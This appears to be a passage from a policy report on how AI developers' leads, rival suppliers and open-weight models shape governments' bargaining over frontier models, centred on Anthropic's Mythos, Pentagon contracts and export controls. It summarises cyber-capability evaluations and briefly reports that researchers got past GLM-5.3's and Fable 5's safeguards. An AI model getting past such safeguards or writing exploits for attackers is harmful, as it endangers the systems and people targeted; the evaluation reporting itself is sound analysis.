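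Work that needs the best model today may not need it for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker wasn't very skilled and often gave only vague instructions. Uren argues that someone could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine, and that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model. He didn't test this, but there is similar evidence from commercial work. In August, Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year.

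According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), organisations often set up an open model once it performs well enough and then never replace it. But other users want more as models improve. An agency that was happy with summaries of reports might see what an AI agent can do and decide that it needs one, which would make last year's substitute inadequate again.

### When the work is a contest

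In cyber defence, a model's value depends on how it compares with the opponent's. A defender with the weaker model is at a disadvantage, however good that model is by last year's standards.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. A defender with the best closed model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a model that finds them too. If attackers use the best open-weight model and the lag is five months, this defender has a five-month head start. It would have none if it relied on the same open-weight model, because attackers would get that model on the same day.

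The race can also be much shorter. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the fix before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this interval the patch gap and show that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks within it. If an agency's own model took a month longer to assess such a flaw, the expectation that the model would be much better next year would not protect the agency.

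But the opponent may not have a frontier model. Many criminals use older or free models, and an agency with a slightly better one could stay ahead of them while months behind Anthropic or OpenAI. A weaker model can also be useful against a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when agents built on OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence. The gap that matters in a contest is therefore between the government's model and its opponent's, which may be harder for the government to estimate than the gap to the frontier.

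Each month of lag also leaves a model further behind than it used to. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the slower rate, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long as the best model can, compared with about 36 per cent at the faster rate. AISI's estimates rest on few long tasks, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten both trends.

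### Leads that end

The rule can mislead if it uses today's gap and that gap is about to close. Suppose the company's model is worth 2 units a month more than any substitute, but a rival will match it in four months. At a yearly rate the gap is 24 units, far above the tolerable 7. But a government that left now would lose only 8 units before the rival caught up, plus 6 from switching. That total of 14 is less than the 20 it would lose by accepting the company's terms for two years.

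The government would do better still to accept the terms for four months and then switch. Those four months would cost it about 3.3 units and switching would cost 6, for a total of about 9.3. A company with a short lead should therefore want a long contract, and the government a short one.

If going without the model for four months would expose the power grid to an attack that did 30 units of damage, the government should accept terms it would otherwise refuse. But a four-month lead gives a company leverage only over needs that can't wait four months. Much ordinary government work can wait, since agencies are used to waiting longer than that for new software.

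A developer can also keep renewing its lead. If it releases a better model each time its rivals match the last one, the government always faces a four-month gap, even though no single advantage lasts longer than that. The government can wait for a rival to catch up if it needs one particular ability, but not if it always needs the best model available.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

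Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. It gave access to only about 40 organisations, arguing that the model's ability to attack computer systems made a wider release too dangerous. Its programme for these users, Project Glasswing, was meant to help them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

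Several government agencies wanted access to the model, and the White House began discussing terms with Anthropic. The company was barred from Pentagon contracts at the time but could still do business with the rest of the government. The White House budget office told agencies it was looking into whether they could use the model. One official told Axios that there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. Another accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win supporters in government, but admitted the tactics were working.

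Axios then reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency overseen by the Pentagon, was already using Mythos Preview. One of the sources said others in the department were using it too. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Mythos as a separate national security matter, which allowed the government to seek the model without reopening the contract dispute.

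If the report is right, the NSA's decision makes sense under the rule. Other organisations with access mainly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, which involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, but if it was doing the same, Anthropic's two limits would have barely restricted it. T would then have been close to zero, and with no equal substitute, the agency would have had no reason to go without Mythos. Its use of the model is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon was giving way on the limits.

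Using the model was awkward for the government, which was telling the courts that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Officials evidently thought the model was good enough to use anyway. Even before Mythos, at the height of the dispute, a defence official had told Axios that talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good".

Anthropic got high-level meetings out of this, but no visible concession from the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive. Sources expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon, which kept its designation of Anthropic and continued replacing Claude. The government made an exception for one valuable skill because Anthropic had a large lead in it, but that lead seems to have done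 little for the rest of the contract.

### How large the lead was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and fitted a straight line to the best models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored what the line would have reached about seven months later, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead of the line, so Mythos's lead over its closest rival was only about four months of progress at the trend rate, with a large margin of error.

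The seven-month figure mostly measures the ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may reflect more effort spent looking. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

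Mythos's lead may have mattered less to defenders than the exploit scores suggest. An agency without Mythos could have run several older models over the same code and found many of the same flaws, because such a search is easy to divide up. It would have lost some of Mythos's help in deciding which flaws were real and which were serious. Epoch AI thinks that help could matter a good deal in practice because it saves experts time.

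### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI reported just over three weeks later that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

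This comparison used an early version of Mythos. AISI later found that the newer version completed the attack in six of ten runs, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no other model had done. In July, CAISI still found Mythos well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. OpenAI had come close within a month but had not caught up.

By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got further in the network attack than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's somewhat stronger June successor to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic's lead over closed rivals on this test had lasted about three and a half months at most. Its lead in writing exploits may have lasted longer, since a good result on a simulated network doesn't prove that a model is equally good at writing exploits.

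Open-weight models took longer. GLM-5.2, released in June, got less than half of Mythos Preview's score for writing exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, completed the network attack once in ten attempts. In 41 tasks, it never wrote the most serious kind of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code they want. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

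GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On that schedule, the weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. In late September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Using simple techniques, they also got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

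Anthropic has an interest in warning about open-weight models, which compete with its own. But it had little to gain commercially by saying that a free model had come close to one it had kept from the public. Other testers were more cautious about how close GLM-5.3 had come:

- Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes Anthropic's results as near Mythos Preview, not level with it.
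- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model, but that it still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- Barry put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that lag runs from its release in August, the closed model it matched was older than Mythos Preview.

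GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview in just under five months, but no open-weight model had clearly matched Mythos Preview by the end of October. This mattered less to the US government than what OpenAI was doing, because GLM-5.3 is Chinese. By early May, OpenAI was already helping federal agencies join a programme that gives approved defenders less restricted versions of its models.

An agency that needed good help with cyber defence therefore had another American supplier within about a month of Mythos's announcement, while one that needed the best model for attacking networks had to wait until July. Both periods are shorter than the seven months the Pentagon took to replace Claude. A department that began switching from Anthropic the day it announced Mythos would still have been switching when OpenAI overtook Anthropic on the network test.

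### What could make leads longer

If developers use their best models to speed up their own research, the same lag in months could mean a much larger capability gap. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower when AI doubles its rate of progress, and the follower gets the same speedup four months later. After a year, the follower is still four months behind, but each of those months now represents twice as much progress, so the capability gap has doubled. If the follower never gets tools as good as the leader's, the lag itself will also grow.

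AISI's shorter doubling times fit this account, but something else that sped up progress, such as more computing power, could also explain them. In either case, a lag that a government could tolerate last year may put it at a greater disadvantage now.

Leading companies can also be further ahead than outsiders know. The two versions of Mythos Preview produced quite different results within weeks, and only testers with access to the newer one could have seen the change. Anthropic kept its leverage when it withheld Mythos from the public, because it could still offer the model to chosen agencies. Restricting access also made Mythos harder to copy, because most rivals couldn't collect its answers to train on.

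Developers that trail the frontier may choose to stay behind in some areas. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the best closed models on general tests in October, but a government would have found it weaker at cyber work than those scores implied. If more open-weight developers do this, the open-weight lag could shrink for ordinary work and grow for the work where it would hurt governments most.

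### What could make leads shorter

Faster copying would shorten leads. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond. Graphistry and another firm, Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about level with the leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, but CAISI measured its score for writing exploits at roughly half of GPT-5.5's. If Z.ai did copy, it copied some skills much better than others, possibly because closed models often refuse to write exploits for the public, which leaves few good examples to copy.

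Lambert also doubts that copying will help as much as it used to. Developers increasingly train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and a follower can't get that experience just by collecting a stronger model's answers. He expects open models to stay six to nine months behind. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos within a month, which was probably too soon for copying to be the cause. Several companies were working on the same problem, and such parallel work may threaten any one company's lead more reliably than imitation does.

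If the leading developers stopped improving their models for two months, a follower working at its usual pace could cut a four-month lag to two. But if the leaders delayed only their releases, the pause would narrow only the gap between released models, because they would continue their research and have better models ready when it ended.

If Anthropic alone paused development, OpenAI or Google might overtake it within weeks, making it easier for a government in a dispute with Anthropic to switch. If all the leading American companies paused together, the government would gain nothing by switching between them. It would have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, and the first to do so would probably be one of the Chinese models it is least willing to use.

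## When rival developers insist on the same limits

A rival's model can replace the first company's only if the rival accepts the terms that the first company refused. By the end of April 2026, the Pentagon had found xAI, OpenAI and Google willing to do so for classified work. OpenAI and Google both said they shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so how far their terms differed from Anthropic's depended largely on how they wrote those objections into their contracts.

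### What the rivals agreed to

Only OpenAI has published any of its contract. The main clause it quotes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Another clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A third rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders.

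OpenAI's limits follow the law, whereas Anthropic wanted to bar two uses even where they were lawful. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, draws this contrast in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* and concludes that the published text gives OpenAI no separate right to forbid a lawful use. But repeating the law in a contract can still help the company. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over an illegal search of someone else's data, but it could treat the search as a breach of its contract and perhaps end the agreement.

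The value of such limits depends on what the law forbids. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, argues that the law forbids too little. Agencies can buy most kinds of data about Americans from private companies and analyse it in bulk. The main obstacle was the labour of reading it all, which a model can now do. The post identifies no statute specifically on autonomous weapons, only a department directive, which the department can rewrite and which calls for "appropriate" human judgment without defining the word.

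OpenAI says later changes wouldn't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. Tillipman found limited support for this in the published text. The weapons clause cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause allowing all lawful purposes has no date.

OpenAI renegotiated the surveillance terms within three days. Critics had noticed that the original terms covered only "private information", which left out location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to rework the contract. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and this restriction also covers commercially acquired personal information. The Pentagon also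 affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This seems to go further than the law, since buying such data is mostly legal. But the word "intentionally" may leave room for data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for foreigners. The new clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it bans only what the law already bans.

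According to The Decoder's summary of reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic, the Pentagon's last talks with Anthropic centred on bulk data about Americans. The Pentagon therefore appears to have given OpenAI something close to what it had just denied Anthropic. An official told Axios that Anthropic had not wanted a reasonable discussion. The public backlash may also have made the Pentagon more flexible, or the Pentagon may read the new wording more narrowly than OpenAI does.

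OpenAI also relies on technical control. It says it will supply the model only through the cloud, keep "full discretion" over the filters around it, and involve its own security-cleared staff. If it does, it can block uses on classified systems, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Tillipman points out that this is ironic, because the Pentagon had objected to a company constraining the military. Nobody outside the deal knows what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. The contract that Biddle obtained has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

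Another document suggests the Pentagon wanted a model that would refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. The government blacked out the text under the same heading in the later contract for classified work, so outsiders can't check what it contains.

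Google's terms are known only from press reports. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes wording that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The article treats this as advice, not a binding ban. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* adds that Google can't veto the government's uses and must adjust its safety settings on request. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to "all lawful use", and no limits have become public.

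| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | No known limit |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate oversight | No known limit |
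| Control of safety filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must adjust them on request | Unknown |
| Evidence | Excerpts the company chose to publish | Press reports | A defence official's confirmation |

The three companies gave the Pentagon most of what Anthropic had refused, because the Pentagon now judges first whether a use is lawful. OpenAI may have kept more power than the others, but the clauses that would prove it are secret.

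### Why a shared limit can collapse

Suppose two developers, A and B, both want the same limit on how their models are used. A government contract is worth 4 to a company that wins all of it, or 2 to each if they share it. The government accepts the limit only if both companies insist on it, in which case it buys from both and each gains an extra 1 from keeping the limit.

| | B holds the limit | B gives way |
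|---|---|---|
| **A holds the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A gives way** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B insists on the limits, developer A gets 4 by giving way and 3 by insisting too. If B gives way, A gets 2 by also giving way and 0 by insisting. A therefore does better by giving way whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both give way and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if they both insisted, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

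The outcome can change if the companies care more about the limit. If its survival is worth 3 to each company, each gets 5 when both hold out, more than the 4 it would get by giving way alone. If p is the chance that B holds out, A gets 5p on average by holding out and 4p + 2(1 − p) by giving way, so A should hold out only if p is more than two-thirds.

As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies through fear, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). They were right if the companies valued the limit highly. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, knowing that a rival will hold out doesn't help, because each company still does better by giving way.

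A government can also restore the dilemma by punishing refusal. If each company that refuses loses 2, the reward for refusing together falls from 5 to 3, which is again less than the 4 a company gets by giving in alone. Before the deadline, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that someone involved saw the fight as a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three developers.

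With four companies, one willing supplier can be sufficient if its model is good enough. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by 23 February, so the four could no longer all refuse by the time the letter appeared. It might still have mattered if the other three had refused and xAI's model, Grok, was too weak for some of the work. OpenAI's decision therefore probably did more than xAI's to make the Pentagon's threat to switch credible.

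The table doesn't explain why Anthropic held out alone, for a payoff of 0. It may have wanted to keep its own model out of such work even if another company's model did it. Refusing might also have been good for business. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, argue that a reputation for principle can attract customers because the leading models are nearly interchangeable. They note that users prefer the best model to lower-ranked ones only about six times in ten. But they wrote before Anthropic told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars.

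### What letters and court briefs achieved

The open letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February, four-fifths of them from Google. The next morning Altman told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's "red lines" and that other companies "independently agree with" them. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) noted that this could complicate the Pentagon's plans to replace Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal that night.

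Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. She also reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had resigned over the deal. In April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged their chief executive to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise know about harmful uses or stop them, but the company signed the next day.

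Employees have had more success in changing what their own company builds. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers protested against Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over the work. In February 2026 Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. The company cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web cites records seen by Bloomberg that link the decision to an internal ethics review.

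The clearest contract change was OpenAI's amendment on surveillance. It followed criticism from the public as well as employees, so the letter was only part of the reason for it.

More than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to Business Today (2026), they argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled Anthropic's contract and bought from another company. They defended a developer's right to refuse without punishment, and their argument relied on the Pentagon having substitutes.

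Microsoft (2026) told the same court that it opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or in any way that might mean machines "could independently start a war". Most of its brief concerned money and disruption. The Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude, but contractors had to act at once. Microsoft wanted a pause so that the two sides could negotiate. In May, Microsoft itself agreed to supply AI for classified networks for "lawful operational use".

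The briefs may have helped Anthropic win its preliminary injunction in March. ACT | The App Association's *U.S. District Judge Rita Lin Cites Small Tech Concerns in Ruling* (2026) claims that the judge relied on concerns the group had raised, though a trade group has reason to stress its own influence. But the injunction did little to support a joint refusal, because it left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. At most, the briefs could make it easier for the next company to refuse, and the appeals court's September ruling has since undone some of that benefit.

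### Antitrust law

The companies might have broken the law if their leaders had done what the employees asked. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement to sell to a customer only on shared terms. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), where the customer was also a government, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees.

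AI developers could argue that they wanted to prevent harm, not to raise prices. That might help them, because in 1982 the Supreme Court protected civil rights activists' boycott of white merchants as political expression. But those activists weren't competitors selling a product, and in 1978 the Court rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. It is uncertain how a court would treat a joint refusal by AI companies. The Justice Department, which can bring antitrust cases, is also part of the government the companies would be refusing.

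Companies can act alike without agreeing to, and they can jointly lobby Congress or support a lawsuit. Each could publish its limits and hope the others do the same. That would give some of the assurance the letter called for, but any company can change its published policy, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to work on weapons or surveillance.

The government could also solve the problem by offering every supplier the same limits, since no company would then win business by dropping them. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to make its terms available to all developers. Such an arrangement would not help a developer whose limits the government rejects.

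### Why open weights survive a joint refusal

Even if every developer refused completely and lawfully, the government would still have the open-weight models already published. In the payoff table, an open-weight model is like another supplier that has already conceded and can't withdraw the concession.

If the developers still sold the government closed models with limits, it could use those for permitted work and might need an open-weight model only for the forbidden tasks. The open-weight model's value as a substitute would then depend mainly on how well it does those tasks.

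It seems a weaker model would often be good enough for mass surveillance. Searching ten million messages for criticism of a minister means judging each message separately, and most of those judgments are easy. A cheap model that misjudged some messages could still produce a frightening list, and the people on it would suffer for the errors. Autonomous weapons need more reliability. Anthropic argued that even Claude was not reliable enough for them, and a weaker open-weight model would probably be worse. A joint refusal by developers might therefore delay autonomous weapons built on language models longer than it delayed surveillance.

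### How far a licence binds a government

A publisher can forbid military use in its licence. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defence and national security and for their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta said this was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

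The ban had therefore not stopped researchers outside the reach of American courts. It probably mattered more to American contractors, whose lawyers read licences and whose customers expect compliance. Meta's exception gave these contractors permission they had reason to want, but it also showed how easily a publisher can drop a limit.

A licence would give Meta little power over a US agency that chose to ignore it. When the federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can sue for money in a special court but can't get a court order to stop the infringement. The same rule covers contractors acting with the government's consent. Damages for a model that anyone can download free might be small, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. An agency might still comply to prevent a scandal or stay on good terms with the publisher. It can also avoid the restriction by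 choosing a model such as gpt-oss-120b, whose licence doesn't ban military use.

### Whether companies should be able to refuse

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes such decisions, Understanding AI reported. The best argument for this view is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, who may also be wrong about what a war requires.

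Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies were making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Sanders and Schneier note that tanks and grenades have no ethical guard rails, and think the Pentagon can reasonably ask for products that meet its needs. They argue that Congress should ban any military use of AI that the public finds unacceptable.

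Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never tried to block a particular operation and understood that the department makes military decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he had also called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. Tillipman adds that limits on use are ordinary in government purchasing. When an agency buys commercial software, it starts from the seller's standard terms and has to negotiate for broader rights.

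"Veto" is also a poor word for one company's refusal when other companies will sell. The Pentagon kept Claude until it had replacements, then went ahead without Anthropic's consent. The objection has more force against a joint refusal by all the leading developers, which could deny an elected government something no rival would supply, although open-weight models weaken even that power.

The opposing view is that a government sometimes needs people who will say no. The Astral Codex Ten post points out that soldiers can refuse to fire on protesters or join a coup, and that leaders who expect this are more careful. A fully robotic force would remove that check. The post argues that a promise to obey the law wouldn't replace it, because the executive branch often decides what the law allows. After the September 2001 attacks, its lawyers approved the mass collection of Americans' phone and internet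 records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, and Congress eventually ended it.

A company is a weaker check than a soldier because it usually sets its limits before it knows the facts of a case, and on a classified network it may never learn them. Sanders and Schneier also doubt that corporate resistance lasts, and the deals OpenAI and Google signed support that view. But Congress can take years to pass a law, and until it does, a developer's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left. Tillipman warns that punishing companies for negotiating hard will leave the government with suppliers too afraid to object to bad terms.

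Substitutes weaken the check even when they don't remove it. If an agency has to persuade a rival developer, more people learn what it wants, and some of them may object, resign or talk to reporters, as happened at OpenAI. An agency that downloads a model doesn't have to persuade anyone outside government. A law against mass surveillance would apply whichever model the agency used, but with a downloaded model, only the agency's own staff and overseers could notice a violation.

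## Governments without a frontier developer of their own

Most governments have to get the best closed models from US companies. Their contracts usually matter less to those companies than the Pentagon's do, and even a willing company may have to turn them away, because the US government can forbid the sale. In June 2026, it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. France and Switzerland have their own models, which such an order can't switch off, but neither country is known to have used its model to win better terms from an American developer.

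### A third party to the bargain

A British ministry that cannot agree on terms with Anthropic can still buy from OpenAI or Google, much as the Pentagon did, but it has less bargaining power than the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $100 million a year rather than drop its two limits, and few foreign ministries could offer as much. A company that can easily do without a customer can hold out longer in negotiations and so get better terms.

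A deal may also need the consent of the company's home government. A threat to switch to another model puts pressure on the company, which may already want to sell. In late May 2026, British banks were seeking access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, to check their systems for weaknesses. Reuters reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told Bloomberg TV that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but that the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". If the administration was the obstacle, the banks had little to gain by threatening to leave Anthropic.

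An American rival is a less reliable substitute when the risk is an order from the US government. Suppose a rival's closed model would be worth 60 units to the ministry, and a weaker model on the ministry's own machines would be worth 40. If an order against one American developer has an even chance of also covering the rival, the rival's model is worth 30 units on average once such an order arrives. The weaker model is better protection whenever that chance is above one in three.

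### Who got Mythos and when

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos to a small group that included JPMorgan and several other American banks. Large banks in Britain, the rest of Europe and Japan had to ask for it.

Japan's three largest banks asked the US government for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Bank officials met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent during his visit to Japan on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on their request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, a source expected the banks to have the model in about two weeks (The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026)). Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, also announced a working group of officials and companies to address the risks Mythos posed to banks.

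British banks waited longer for access to Mythos. Seers reported on 14 July, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mainly the British arms of American lenders. The week before, the chief executive of one of the largest British banks had said that the big lenders still had no date for access. Anthropic said it had begun to supply organisations outside the United States and was still coordinating with the US government.

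The European Union had an offer from OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic. On 11 May Politico reported that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI about a new model that could find and exploit software flaws (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states to offer support (Payment Expert (2026)). Commission officials then arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to request access to Mythos. Within days, Anthropic told the Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its programme for early users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU body with access.

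ENISA got access more than three months after Anthropic's offer. The two sides first had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and the American export order followed. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

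Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations received it. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, but one withheld model is weak evidence of that, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release about a week earlier.

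AISI can offer its skill at testing models in return for access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. But Anthropic can get much of the same service in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promises US government partners wider early access to the company's models, along with staff to help test them. Having this substitute for AISI weakens Britain's position with Anthropic, just as a rival model weakens a developer's position with a government.

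### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to supply either model to any place outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

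The US government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security agencies' defences. By this account, allied governments had to wait partly so that the United States could protect itself first.

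Anthropic maintained that the Amazon technique had only exposed routine defensive work. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one attack Fable had written. The company wanted the order lifted, so it had a motive to play down the problem. But CAISI agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong both before and after Anthropic improved them.

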